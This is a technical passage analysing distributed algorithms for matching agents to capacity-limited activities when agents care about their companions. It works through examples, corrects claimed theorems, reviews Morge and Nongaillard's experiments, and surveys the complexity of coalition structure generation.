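The order of proposals affects the steps but has little effect on the result. Whenever agent 1 or 2 proposes to the clubs, some group that includes that agent scores at least as high as any group without it. Once both have proposed, the pair scores 16 by the total or 8 by the minimum, and every other group scores much lower. Agents 3 and 4 always end up proposing to the balls, where the inclusive rule takes both and the selective rule keeps one. If the selective rule keeps agent 4, the outcome is A with agents 3 and 4 exchanged.

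The tie-breaking rule can affect total satisfaction. When several groups tie for best, Morge and Nongaillard's code keeps the first one it examines, and in their run this twice let a newcomer replace an equally satisfied participant. Suppose instead that current participants win every tie, even against a larger group, that the score is the minimum, and that agent 3 proposes first. Agent 3 alone at the clubs scores 5. Adding agent 1 or 2 would leave the minimum at 5, so the group refuses each of them. The friends share the balls, agent 4 ends up inactive, and agent 3 stays alone at the clubs. Total satisfaction is then 13, compared with 17 in A.

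Neither rule finds C, in which every juggler has at least 3. To reach it, agents 1 and 2 would have to leave the clubs for the balls, but they are the best possible group at the clubs, so no test there would make them leave. Scoring by the minimum does not help, because it protects only the worst-off member of each group, and agent 4, the worst-off juggler in A, belongs to no group.

### What the score does and does not protect

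Under the selective rule, the group already at an activity is always one of the candidates, so the activity's score never falls as proposals come in, much as a college's prospects never worsen in deferred acceptance. Under the inclusive rule, the score can fall. For example, the total at the balls drops from 1 to −2 when agent 4 joins agent 3.

With minimum satisfaction as the score, this makes the selective rule's outcome individually rational. The first participant at an activity is there alone, so its utility is its interest, which is at least 0. The minimum never falls after that, so nobody placed at an activity ends up with utility below 0, and inactive agents have utility exactly 0. The same argument holds for the faster version.

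The same score can exclude agents to whom nobody objects. Suppose a hiker's interest in the hike is 5, a newcomer's is 4, and neither cares about the other. The minimum is 5 for the hiker alone and 4 for the pair, so the rule excludes the newcomer however many places are free. Only a liking for each other's company can offset this. Morge and Nongaillard's tests avoid the problem by pairing the selective rule with total satisfaction and the inclusive rule with the minimum.

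### Cohesion and empty places

The inclusive rule does guarantee a *cohesive* matching, which Morge and Nongaillard define as one in which every activity that an agent finds attractive, and more interesting than its own, is full. The definition depends only on agents' interest in activities, not on their companions. They justify this with the idea from social psychology that a group's cohesion depends more on how much its members like the activity than on how much they like each other.

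To prove that the inclusive rule always returns a cohesive matching, suppose that it does not. Then some agent *i* finds an activity *a* attractive and more interesting than its own, and *a* has a free place at the end. Agent *i* must have proposed to *a* and either failed to get a place there or later lost it, because *i* ended up at an activity further down its list or became inactive after working through the entire list. Under the inclusive rule this can happen only when *a* is full. Activity *a* then stays full, because each later test removes one agent from a group that is one over capacity. This contradicts the assumption that *a* has a free place at the end.

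Cohesion is a weak guarantee for the jugglers. All four prefer clubs to balls and balls to nothing, so a matching is cohesive exactly when two jugglers have the clubs and the other two have the balls. There are six such matchings. One is C, and four split up both the friends and the pair who dislike each other, each with a total of 12 and a minimum of 1. The sixth is B, which the inclusive rule returns even though it is the only one of the six that is not individually rational.

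Cohesion is much like a property that matching theorists call *non-wastefulness*. Wakasugi, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain how non-wastefulness relates to Gale and Shapley's stability in *Compatible k-Relaxations of Fairness and Non-Wastefulness Under Hereditary Constraints*. A blocking pair arises when a student wants a place that is empty or one held by someone whom the college ranks lower. The second case is called *justified envy*. A matching without justified envy is *fair*, a matching in which nobody can claim an empty place is non-wasteful, and a stable matching is both.

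Cohesion is non-wastefulness judged only by each agent's interest in activities. A is not cohesive, because it leaves a place at the balls unused while agent 4, who likes balls, is idle. But A is non-wasteful under the agents' full preferences, because agent 4 would get −1 at the balls with agent 3 and prefers to do nothing.

Other definitions account for preferences about who is placed together. *Fairness and Non-wastefulness in Matching with Siblings and Initial Enrollments* (2026) defines a matching as non-wasteful if no family can get a joint assignment it strictly prefers by claiming unused seats, without changing other families' assignments. Unused seats include any that the family's own children would give up in the move. A single agent's interest in an activity cannot represent a family's preferences over where all its children go together.

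Wakasugi and colleagues also show how to trade empty places against objections. When limits are more complicated than a capacity, such as daycare rules that require more staff for younger children, a matching that is both fair and non-wasteful may not exist. They therefore weaken both properties using a number *k*. No more than *k* students may envy any one student, and a place that someone wants may stay empty only if filling it would make more than *k* others object. They prove that some matching always meets both conditions for the same *k*, but that tightening either condition by one can make this impossible. Students in their model care about colleges and not about classmates, but the two activity rules involve a similar trade-off. The inclusive rule fills a free place whatever the participants think of the newcomer, while the selective rule may leave it empty because one participant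 objects strongly enough.

### Refused agents never come back

In deferred acceptance, a college never regrets rejecting a student, but a group may regret refusing someone, because its opinion of a newcomer depends on who is in the group, and its members can change after the refusal.

Suppose one activity has two places, and three agents propose to it in the order Dora, Emil, Femi. Dora has an interest of 5, Emil 4 and Femi 6. Dora and Emil each subtract 4 for the other's company, and so do Dora and Femi. Emil and Femi each add 1 for the other's company.

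| Proposal | Scores by total satisfaction | Scores by minimum satisfaction | Result under the selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Dora 5 | Dora 5 | Dora joins |
| Emil | Dora 5, Emil 4, both 1 | Dora 5, Emil 4, both 0 | Group refuses Emil |
| Femi | Dora 5, Femi 6, both 3 | Dora 5, Femi 6, both 1 | Femi replaces Dora |

Femi ends up alone with a utility of 6 and a place still open. If Emil joined, Emil's utility would rise from 0 to 5 and Femi's from 6 to 7, so the two form a blocking coalition. But Emil struck the activity off the list when Dora was there, and nobody asks Emil again. The outcome is also not Nash stable. Nash stability requires only that no single agent gains by moving to another existing coalition or going alone, and Emil would gain by joining Femi.

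The inclusive rule happens to do well here. It admits Dora and Emil without a test, and when Femi arrives, it compares the three pairs. Emil and Femi score 12 in total, far more than the other pairs, so Dora leaves.

The example also contradicts a theorem in *Distributed Matching between Individuals and Activities with Additively Separable Preferences*, where Morge and Nongaillard (2017) state that the exact version of the selective rule always gives a Pareto-optimal outcome when the score is total satisfaction. Putting Emil with Femi is better for both of them and no worse for Dora, who is inactive either way. The example fits the paper's model because dividing the interests by ten and the affinities by five brings them into its range from −1 to 1 and scales all three agents' utilities equally.

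The proof goes wrong when it considers an agent who would be better off at an activity that turned it away. It concludes that some member of the improved group must be worse off than before. That would follow if the members who caused the refusal were still there, but Dora had left. Morge and Nongaillard reason the same way in their slides on the algorithm, *Affectation distribuée d'individus à des activités avec des préférences additivement séparables*, where an agent gives way if its presence bothers the group. In the example, Emil's presence bothered a group that no longer exists. The 2018 journal version omits the theorem and gives no proof of stability for the selective rule. Instead, it reports how often the faster version's outcomes are Pareto-optimal in tests.

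Letting refused agents propose again whenever a group changes would fix this example. But the argument that the rule ends would then fail, because lists would no longer only get shorter. With preferences like those of the three agents who each prefer a different partner, the proposals could cycle forever, as they can in the medical match with couples.

Both rules can also be unstable because an agent that gets a place stops looking, even if a friend later settles at an activity further down its list. Agents choose where to propose by interest alone, and affinity counts only once two agents have turned up at the same activity. Suppose Gus has an interest of 2 in clubs and 1 in balls, Hana has the reverse, and each gains 100 from the other's company. Gus proposes to the clubs and Hana to the balls. Both activities are empty, so both agents get places, for a total of 4. Together at either activity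 they would have had 203. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the shortfall arbitrarily large, so neither rule has an approximation factor.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a fast rule. Fomenko and Varricchio (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem*, study a model in which an agent's utility is also the sum of its interest in the activity and the values it gives to its companions. The model is the special case of the individuals/activities problem in which every activity has room for everyone. Earlier work had shown that finding the highest total is NP-hard with three or more activities, even if all values are 0 or 1. Fomenko and Varricchio prove that when values can be negative, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest total unless P = NP. So Morge and Nongaillard had good reason to use a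 heuristic, a method that aims for good results without a guarantee. The case of Gus and Hana, however, has no negative values. For such cases, a fast method guarantees more than half the highest total when activities have no capacity limits. The two rules fall short of the highest total here because of how their agents choose where to propose.

### Two statements about individual rationality

Morge and Nongaillard compare their rules with the matchings that have the highest total and the highest minimum. Two of their statements about these matchings need correcting.

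A matching with the highest total satisfaction need not be individually rational, although Morge and Nongaillard state in an English version of the paper that it always is. Suppose that two agents can share one activity and that neither has any interest in the activity itself. One values the other's company at 5, and the other values the first's at −1. Putting them together gives a total of 4 and every other matching gives 0, so maximizing the total puts them together even though the second agent would rather be inactive. The selective rule does the same when it scores by total satisfaction, so it does not guarantee individual rationality either. The French version no longer makes this claim and instead gives the guarantee for matchings with the highest minimum satisfaction.

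That guarantee is correct. Leaving every agent inactive is always possible and gives a minimum of 0, so a matching with the highest minimum gives no agent less than 0. But an example in the French version contradicts this. For four jugglers whose interests and affinities differ from those used here, Morge and Nongaillard correctly list two matchings with the highest minimum. One has agents 1 and 4 at the clubs and 2 and 3 at the balls, and the other has 3 and 4 at the clubs and 1 and 2 at the balls. They then state that neither is individually rational.

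Their own numbers show that both are. In the matching with 3 and 4 at the clubs, those two are the worst off, each with a utility of about 0.083 by the calculation given earlier for agent 3. In the other matching, the worst-off agent is 1, who shares the clubs with 4 and gets the same 0.083. Both values are above 0. The printed run of the inclusive rule also gives 0.083 for agents 3 and 4 at the clubs.

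## How the two rules performed in tests

Neither rule guarantees a high total satisfaction, so only experiments can show how well they usually perform. Morge and Nongaillard published their first tests in 2017 and extended them in a longer English version and in the French article of 2018. They used the faster version of the selective rule, which expels at most one agent per proposal. The selective rule scored groups by total satisfaction, and the inclusive rule scored them by minimum satisfaction. Morge and Nongaillard report total satisfaction as an average per agent, on a scale from −1 to 1.

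### Small cases against an exact solver

The small cases had two activities and between 2 and 20 agents, with 100 random cases for each size. Each activity could take half the agents, rounded up, so there was room for everyone. CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program from IBM, searched for the matching with the highest total. The selective rule came close to CPLEX's totals and was 25 times faster with 20 agents. In the June 2017 version, Morge and Nongaillard also checked every matching for cases of up to 12 agents, and the rule again came close to the best total.

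These cases suited a rule whose agents propose by interest, because company counted for little in them. The model divides affinities by the number of all other agents, so company in a group of ten out of 20 contributes at most 9/19, about 0.47, while interest can contribute up to 1. Random likes and dislikes also tend to cancel out. If the values were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the company term for a random group of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, against 0.58 for interest. Friends with opposite tastes who care greatly about each other, like Gus and Hana, would be very rare.

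The inclusive rule reached a slightly higher minimum than the solver and was 120 times faster with 20 agents. The solver therefore had not found the highest possible minimum, and Morge and Nongaillard describe its result as an approximation. The cause may be an error in the program printed in their appendix, which counts an agent's affinity for everyone who has a place at any activity, even a different one from the agent's own. Jugglers 1 and 2 would get credit for each other's company even with one at the clubs and the other at the balls. The comparison therefore does not show how far the inclusive rule falls short of the best minimum. The formula printed for the highest total has the same error, but the June 2017 version gives it correctly, and the check of every matching does not depend on it.

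Another comparison used a general method for hedonic games that looks for a *contractually individually stable* matching, in which no agent can gain by moving without making someone in its old or new group worse off. The method must list every group each agent would accept, and the number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent, so it soon became slow. The selective rule avoids these lists because its agents form groups around activities.

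Morge and Nongaillard could test Pareto-optimality only for up to 13 agents, because the test compares a matching with all the alternatives. Thirteen agents who can each choose one of two activities or neither have up to 3¹³ assignments, about 1.6 million. In these cases, 95 percent of the selective rule's outcomes were Pareto-optimal and 96 percent were individually rational. The failures are not evidence against the theorem that the example of Dora, Emil and Femi contradicts, because that theorem concerned only the exact version of the rule.

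### Larger cases against hill-climbing

Exact solvers were too slow for larger cases, so Morge and Nongaillard compared the rules with *hill-climbing*. This method starts from a random sound matching and changes it by moving one agent to another activity or, if that activity is full, swapping the agent with one of its participants. It keeps only changes that raise the score and stops when no such change remains.

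Hill-climbing can get stuck at matching C, which has a total of 14, although matching A has a total of 17. Any swap between the clubs and the balls splits up the friends and lowers the total to 12. Making agent 1 or 2 inactive lowers it to 7, and making agent 3 or 4 inactive lowers it to 13. Hill-climbing does better when it aims for the highest minimum. If it starts with all four jugglers placed and always makes the best available move, it ends at C, which neither of the two rules finds.

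The larger random cases had 2 to 10 activities and up to 100 agents, again with 100 cases per setting. On average, the selective rule reached higher totals than hill-climbing, and the inclusive rule reached higher minimums. Morge and Nongaillard (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Egalitarian Matching between Individuals and Activities*, also report that a rule aimed at the minimum beat local search, which includes hill-climbing. However, programmers often restart hill-climbing many times and keep the best result, whereas the tests as described used one starting point per case, which makes it a modest baseline.

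Companions mattered even less here than in the small cases. With 100 agents and ten activities, each activity takes ten agents, so an agent's companions contribute at most 9/99, about 0.09, while interest can contribute up to 1.

In the French article, Morge and Nongaillard added a restriction to the inclusive rule's tests by making every interest and affinity positive and giving the activities enough places for everyone. The rule then always places every agent, because it leaves an agent out only when every activity is full, and the other agents are too few to fill all the places. Since all values are positive, every agent has a utility above 0, so these tests exclude outcomes like matching B, which is not individually rational.

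### The distributed version

Both rules also have a distributed version, in which each agent and each activity is a separate program, or process, and the processes exchange messages. Another process, the *solver*, starts the others and records who is where. Suppose jugglers 2 and 3 have the clubs and juggler 1 proposes to join:

1. Juggler 1's process sends a proposal to the clubs' process.
2. The clubs' process asks the processes of jugglers 1, 2 and 3 for their utilities in each possible group. It sets aside any other proposals that arrive in the meantime.
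3. The pair of 1 and 2 has the highest score, so the clubs' process tells juggler 3's process that 3 has lost the place.
4. Juggler 3's process reports this to the solver and waits for an acknowledgement. It then sends a confirmation to the clubs' process and proposes to the balls.
5. The clubs' process accepts juggler 1 and turns to the proposals it had set aside.

The confirmation is necessary because messages can arrive out of order. The solver stops as soon as its record shows every agent as placed or permanently inactive. If the message that juggler 1 had gained a place arrived before the message that juggler 3 had lost one, the solver might return a matching with three jugglers at the clubs. In their slides, Morge and Nongaillard say the difficulties of the design are synchronising the processes and detecting the end. Message timing also affects the order in which proposals arrive,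 so two runs on the same preferences can end differently.

The table gives average running times in milliseconds for 100 agents and ten activities. The times differ between versions of the paper, sometimes by a large factor.

| Rule and version | Single process | Distributed | Hill-climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, June 2017 | 18 | 9 | 1,660 |
| Selective, longer English version | 13 | 4 | 170,857 |
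| Inclusive, longer English version | 7 | 2 | 433,496 |
| Inclusive, French article | 13 | 9 | 2,969 |

The distributed version was faster in every row. In the longer English version, a single process was faster only for small problems, up to about 20 agents for the selective rule and about 40 for the inclusive rule. The French article reports speed-ups of up to five times on a single computer with eight processor cores. On separate computers, the delay from sending every message over a network could easily outweigh a saving of a few milliseconds. The hill-climbing times differ by a factor of more than 100 between versions, so they are weak evidence of how slow a well-written search would be.

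### Older people and holiday tours

The project that funded this work planned to serve several thousand older people. Morge and Nongaillard tested the rules on data from 102 of them and ten holiday tours. For comparison, the last row shows the result of leaving everyone inactive.

| Method | Average utility | Minimum utility | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, single process | 0.154 | not reported | 263 |
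| Selective, distributed | 0.156 | not reported | 210 |
| Hill-climbing for the total | −0.066 | not reported | 49,116 |
| Inclusive, single process | not reported | 0.0 | 22 |
| Inclusive, distributed | not reported | 0.0 | 44 |
| Hill-climbing for the minimum | not reported | −0.433 | 20,643 |
| Everyone inactive | 0 | 0 | none |

The French article gives 11,221 ms instead of 49,116 for hill-climbing for the total and otherwise has the same figures.

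The selective rule's 0.154 improves on leaving everyone inactive and corresponds to a total of about 15.7 for the 102 people. The best possible total is unknown because the exact solver was too slow for this case. The inclusive rule's minimum of 0 is no better than leaving everyone inactive, but it means that nobody ended up on a tour they would rather have skipped, which the rule does not guarantee.

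Both hill-climbing results are worse than leaving everyone inactive. The search started with everyone on a tour. The June 2017 version and the French article both say that an agent could move to inactivity, but the longer English version does not mention it. Even a search that can take people off tours can get stuck below 0. Suppose three people each value a tour at −3 and each companion at 1.25. Each has a utility of −0.5, for a total of −1.5. If one leaves, the other two drop to −1.75 each, which lowers both the total and the minimum. All three would have to leave together, but hill-climbing moves only one person at a time.

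This explanation works less well for the minimum of −0.433 with 102 people, because one person's departure changes anyone else's utility by at most 1/202, about 0.005. Moving the worst-off person to inactivity would therefore raise the minimum unless someone else's utility was within 0.005 of theirs. Such a near-tie is possible, but the published descriptions do not show whether one occurred or whether the search in this test was unable to leave people inactive. Either way, the large gap between −0.433 and 0 reflects the search more than the inclusive rule.

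The same figure casts doubt on the restriction to positive values in the French article's tests, which Morge and Nongaillard justify by saying that their practical application has only such values. If every interest and affinity were positive, nobody on a tour could have a utility of −0.433, so some of the 102 people must have disliked a tour or a companion.

The selective rule took 263 ms here, about twenty times as long as on random cases of nearly the same size. Larger groups would explain this, because each proposal then involves more comparisons, but the article does not give the tours' capacities.

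### Gaps and later tests

Morge and Nongaillard report each rule only on the measure it is meant to improve, so the tests cannot show how much total satisfaction is lost under the inclusive rule, or how the worst-off agent fares under the selective rule. All reported preferences are also assumed to be true in the tests, so the results do not show what happens if people misreport them. The software calculated the utilities, and no follow-up with the older people shows whether they enjoyed the tours or the company. The longer English version lists a review of the system based on real data as future work.

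Neither Morge and Nongaillard nor anyone else appears to have tested either rule since. By 2019 Morge was publishing on load balancing and parcel collection, according to the publication list in LIRIS's *Maxime Morge*. Others could repeat the tests with ScaIA, the program used to run them, which CRIStAL's *Software* lists as a beta version under an open licence.

The nearest independent comparison concerns students who choose courses and care about sharing them with friends. *Distributed course allocation with asymmetric friendships* (2023) uses rankings from 177 second-year students, and simulations of 40 to 90 students that draw on real rankings of nine courses. It tests two common alternatives instead of the selective and inclusive rules. In *random serial dictatorship*, students choose their courses one student at a time in a random order. In the *Harvard Business School draft*, they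 take turns picking one course each, and the order reverses after every round. Under both, students early or in the middle of the order did well, and those at the end did considerably worse. Morge and Nongaillard's averages over many random cases would not show such a pattern.

The course tests also included a greedy method in which all students take the courses they want, regardless of capacity. Under this method, the benefit from shared courses grew steadily with the number of students, but so did the number of assignments that exceeded capacity. Both activity rules respect capacities, so a fair test of how well they bring friends together would compare them with other methods that do the same.

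## Maximising total satisfaction

Morge and Nongaillard could compare the selective rule with the best possible total only in small cases, because the number of matchings grows quickly with the number of agents. If agents may form any groups, 10 agents can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways and 20 agents in about 5 × 10¹³ ways. A computer that checked a billion partitions a second would need about 14 hours for 20 agents and about 147 years for 25.

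Researchers on multi-agent systems call the search for the best partition *coalition structure generation*. They give each coalition *C* a single value *v*(*C*), which may be its members' total satisfaction or an amount of money, and look for the partition with the highest sum of values. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, mention delivery companies that share loads and buyers who combine their orders to get a discount.

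### Solving small groups first

The standard exact method is a dynamic programme that works through the coalitions from smallest to largest. For each one, it compares the value of keeping the members together with the best total from splitting them into two groups, using the best totals it has already found for those groups.

Suppose the organiser now has clubs for all four jugglers, and each group must hire its own room at a cost of 3. A group's value is 5 per member, plus 6 if it contains both friends (1 and 2), minus 4 if it contains both 3 and 4, and minus 3 for the room.

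| Coalition | Value together | Best split | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one juggler | 2 | none | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 13 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 13 |
| 3, 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| any other pair | 7 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 |
| 1, 2 and either 3 or 4 | 18 | 13 + 2 = 15 | 18 |
| 3, 4 and either 1 or 2 | 8 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 19 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 20 |

The last row gives the best total, 20, which comes from a group of three and a juggler alone. The row for the group of three shows that splitting it further would not help. The best partition therefore groups the friends with either 3 or 4 and leaves the other alone.

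The amount of computation depends on the number of ways to split coalitions in two. Each of the *n* agents is in the first part, in the second part or outside the coalition, so there are at most 3ⁿ splits. Excluding empty parts and counting mirror images once leaves (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2.

| Agents | Partitions | Coalitions | Splits to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 1,023 | 28,501 |
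| 20 | about 5.2 × 10¹³ | 1,048,575 | about 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 27 | about 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 134,217,727 | about 3.8 × 10¹² |

With four agents, the programme does more work than checking every partition, but with 20 it does about 30,000 times less. It also needs a lot of memory because it stores results for every coalition. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) notes that it must process a large share of the coalitions before it produces any useful partition, so stopping it early gains little.

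A similar programme adds activities one at a time. For the original four jugglers, with two places at each activity, it first finds the best use of the balls for every set of jugglers. It then tries every group at the clubs and adds the best use of the balls for the rest. With the friends at the clubs, the total is 16 + 1 = 17. The total is 6 + 8 = 14 with 3 and 4 there, 10 + 2 = 12 with one from each pair, and 5 + 8 = 13 with 3 or 4 alone. All other choices give less, so matching A does have the highest total.

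### Skipping parts of the search

Rahwan and colleagues reduce the search by sorting partitions into classes according to the sizes of their coalitions. Four agents have five classes: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. With 24 agents there are only 1,575. No partition in a class can be worth more than the sum of the highest values for coalitions of those sizes. For the jugglers who hire rooms, these limits are 19, 20, 26, 17 and 8, in the same order as the classes above. Once the search has found the partition worth 20, it needs to look only at the class 2+2, which has three partitions. The limit of 26 for that class is too high because it counts the pair of friends, worth 13, twice.

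This search can stop early and still return a good partition. With one set of random values for 27 agents, it found the best partition in 0.175 percent of the time an improved dynamic programme took. In its least favourable test it was only 1.7 times as fast, and in the worst case it may have to check every partition.

A method that stops early must search some minimum number of partitions before it can guarantee anything about its result. Rahwan and colleagues recount a 1999 result for coalitions with non-negative values. If a search covers the partition into one coalition and all partitions into two, the best partition it finds is worth at least 1/*n* of the maximum. This is because the best partition overall has at most *n* coalitions, so one of them has at least 1/*n* of the total value, and that coalition appears in one of the partitions searched. The search covers 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, or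 524,288 for 20 agents, and no search of that size or smaller can guarantee a larger fraction.

A third approach, integer programming, gives each possible coalition a variable equal to 1 if it forms and 0 if not, and requires the chosen coalitions to include every agent exactly once. A general solver can then look for the highest total satisfaction. But the number of variables doubles with each extra agent, and Rahwan and colleagues report that CPLEX ran out of memory above 18 agents.

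The fastest recent programs combine dynamic programming with the search by size class. In *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024), Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues observed that a dynamic programme need not split coalitions of every size. For four agents, it can skip the 12 splits of three-agent coalitions, out of 25 splits in total, because splitting only coalitions of four and two reaches every class. Their program, SMART, works out in advance which sizes to split for each number of agents, then runs the dynamic programme alongside a search by size class. Each method discards classes that the other has finished.

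SMART was faster than earlier programs on every type of random values that its designers tried. These programs included ODP-IP, from Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues' *A hybrid exact algorithm for complete set partitioning*. SMART's worst-case time depends on its dynamic programme, which took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents, 427 seconds for 25 and 3,390 seconds for 27. In *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026) report lower worst-case times for a related program, SEFAR, which took 1.0 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, compared with SMART's 12.3 seconds for 22. The SMART and SEFAR papers used the same model of processor, but SEFAR may run more processes in parallel, and neither paper compares the two programs directly.

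Between 20 and 27 agents, SMART's dynamic programme became about three times slower with each extra agent, as the 3ⁿ count predicts. At that rate, 30 agents would take about a day and 40 about 170 years. Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto show in *Set Partitioning via Inclusion–Exclusion* that if the values are small whole numbers, a different method's running time only doubles with each extra agent. That is still too slow for hundreds of agents.

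These methods are slow partly because their input is so large. A list of values for all coalitions of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, and the running time of the dynamic programme grows only as about the 1.58th power of that number. If each agent instead gives one number for each possible companion, the input is far smaller, and a much faster method might be possible.

### Values for pairs of agents

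In an additively separable game, total satisfaction depends only on which pairs of agents are together. If agent 1 values agent 2 at 3 and agent 2 values agent 1 at −1, putting them together adds 2 to the total, however the other agents are grouped. The clearing house can therefore replace the two values for each pair with their sum.

If no pair of agents has a negative sum, putting everyone in one group gives the highest total. If no pair has a positive sum, putting each agent in a separate group does. The problem is hard only when both kinds of pair occur. It is also studied as *clique partitioning*, and *Troika algorithm* (2025) traces its formulation as an integer programme to 1989. This programme has one variable for each pair instead of one for each coalition, so 20 agents need 190 variables instead of about a million. It also needs a rule that if agents 1 and 2 are in the same group,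 and so are 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 are too. Solving it can still take exponential time. Heuristics now handle test cases with 2,000 agents.

The problem becomes easy when coalitions have at most two members, as with room-mates or tennis partners. The clearing house then chooses the non-overlapping pairs with the highest total satisfaction. Graph theorists call this a *maximum-weight matching*, and fast algorithms for it have existed since 1965. Such a set of pairs always exists, even when no stable one does. In the cycle of three agents who each prefer a different partner, suppose each values its favourite at 2 and the other at 1. Every pair then gives the maximum total of 3, but another pair blocks it.

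### Larger groups with a size limit

Limiting coalitions to three agents makes the problem NP-hard, even if nobody dislikes anyone. Suppose that any two agents are either friends, who value each other at 1, or neutral, who value each other at 0. No agent in a group of three can have a utility above 2, so the total reaches 2*n* only if all *n* agents can be divided into trios of mutual friends. Deciding whether this is possible is known to be NP-hard, even when nobody has more than four friends.

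Fioravantes, Gahlawat and Melissinos (2025), in *Exact Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Forming Coalitions of Constrained Maximum Size*, looked for networks of friends in which the best total is still easy to find. In their model, values are symmetric and never negative, so only the size limit prevents one large group. Even so, filling the groups is not always best. For example, if six people form two trios of mutual friends, with one further friendship between the trios, and each car holds four, then giving each trio its own car keeps six friendships together, while filling one car and putting the remaining pair in another keeps at most five.

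Their main algorithm works well if the groups are small and the network resembles a tree. *Treewidth*, written *t*, measures this resemblance and is 1 for a tree and *n* − 1 for a network in which all *n* agents are friends. The algorithm divides the network at sets of at most *t* + 1 agents. For each set, it stores only which of these agents share a group and how full their groups are. With size limit *C*, the running time is (*tC*) to a power proportional to *t*, multiplied by a polynomial in *n*, so for fixed *t* and *C* it grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

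Fioravantes and colleagues also prove that a much faster algorithm is unlikely, even for star-like networks, in which every friendship includes at least one of a few agents. Such an algorithm would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time. Friendship networks at a school or workshop, where many small circles overlap, may have a high treewidth, and the existing algorithm would then be slow.

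### Why no fast algorithm comes close

Without a size limit on coalitions, dislikes make the highest total hard to approximate. Fomenko and Varricchio's result rules out guaranteeing any fixed fraction of it, and a stricter limit holds even without activities. In *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of *n*^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above 0. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 agents, this factor is about 933, so an algorithm that achieved it would guarantee only about a thousandth of the highest total.

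The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest *clique* (a set of people who all know each other) in a network. Earlier work showed that no fast algorithm can approximate the size of the largest clique within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) unless P = NP. Bullinger and colleagues turn any network into a game in which high total satisfaction implies a large clique.

The game has one agent for each person and an extra agent, the hub. The hub and every other agent value each other at 1. Two people who know each other have value 0 for each other, and two people who do not have value −1. (The proof also works for any fixed dislike stronger than −1.)

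1. If the largest clique has *k* people, the clearing house can put them with the hub and leave everyone else alone. The hub gets *k* and each of the *k* people gets 1, so the total is 2*k*. The maximum is therefore at least 2*k*.
2. Now take any matching that an algorithm returns, with total *T*. Groups without the hub contain only values of 0 or −1, so splitting them up cannot lower the total.
3. If the hub's group contains two people who do not know each other, remove one of them. This loses 2, the value that this person and the hub had for each other. It also removes at least one mutual dislike, which had cost 2, so the total does not fall.
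4. Repeat until everyone left with the hub knows everyone else there. These *m* people form a clique, and the total is 2*m*, which is at least *T*.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla all know each other and Dan knows only Carla. If all four are in the hub's group, the hub's links contribute 8 to the total and 4 is subtracted because Dan does not know Ana or Ben, leaving 4. Removing Dan loses the 2 from his link to the hub but also removes the penalty of 4, so the total rises to 6, twice the size of the clique of Ana, Ben and Carla.

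If an algorithm had an approximation factor of *c*, then *T* would be at least 2*k*/*c*, and the four steps would give a clique of at least *k*/*c* people. The steps are fast, so a fast algorithm with a factor of *n*^(1−ε) would approximate the largest clique equally well, which is impossible unless P = NP. The extra agent does not affect the argument, since ε can be any positive number.

An earlier proof of the same limit used dislikes of −*n*, which grow with the number of agents and outweigh anything an agent could gain from the others. The new proof shows that the limit holds even when dislikes are only as strong as likes. But if zeros are excluded, so that all values are 1 or −1, and both agents in each pair feel the same, nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum.

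### What fast algorithms can guarantee

A best set of pairs comes close to this limit. *Online Coalition Formation under Random Arrival or Coalition Dissolution* (Bullinger and Romen, 2023) gives a short proof that it always reaches at least 1/*n* of the highest total. Let *P* be the sum of the values of all pairs that have a positive value. The highest total is at most *P*. If *n* is even, a round-robin schedule pairs every two agents exactly once over *n* − 1 rounds, and the pairs within a round do not overlap. After dropping the pairs with negative values, the rounds' totals add up to *P*, so at least one round is worth *P*/(*n* − 1) or more. The best set of pairs is worth at least as much as that round. If *n* is odd, one agent sits out each round and there are *n* rounds, so the best set of pairs is worth at least *P*/*n*.

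The guarantee is weak when agents like one another. If everyone values everyone else at 1, putting all *n* agents in one group gives a total of *n*(*n* − 1), while pairing them gives at most *n*. An organiser could spot this case and put everyone together, but by the clique argument no fast algorithm can do much better than the guarantee in all cases.

Bullinger and colleagues found a much better guarantee for games in which the values that agents assign to one another add up to at least 0, even if many agents dislike each other. Their fast randomised algorithm has an approximation factor proportional to log *n*. It relies on an existing algorithm for a related score, which adds up the values inside groups, subtracts those between groups and halves the result.

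Let *W* be the sum of the values inside groups and *A* the sum between them. The score is (*W* − *A*)/2, and the total satisfaction is *W*, which equals the score plus (*W* + *A*)/2. Since *W* + *A* is the sum of all the values in the game, it is the same for every matching, so the matching with the best score also has the best total. If this sum is at least 0, a matching whose score is within some factor of the best also has a total within that factor of the best.

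The existing algorithm makes only two groups, which at most doubles the factor. If a coin toss assigns each group in the best matching to one of two large groups, agents who were together stay together, and any other two agents end up together half the time. The expected total is therefore *W* + *A*/2, where *W* is the total value within the original groups and *A* is the total value between them. Twice this is *W* plus the sum of all values, which is at least *W*.

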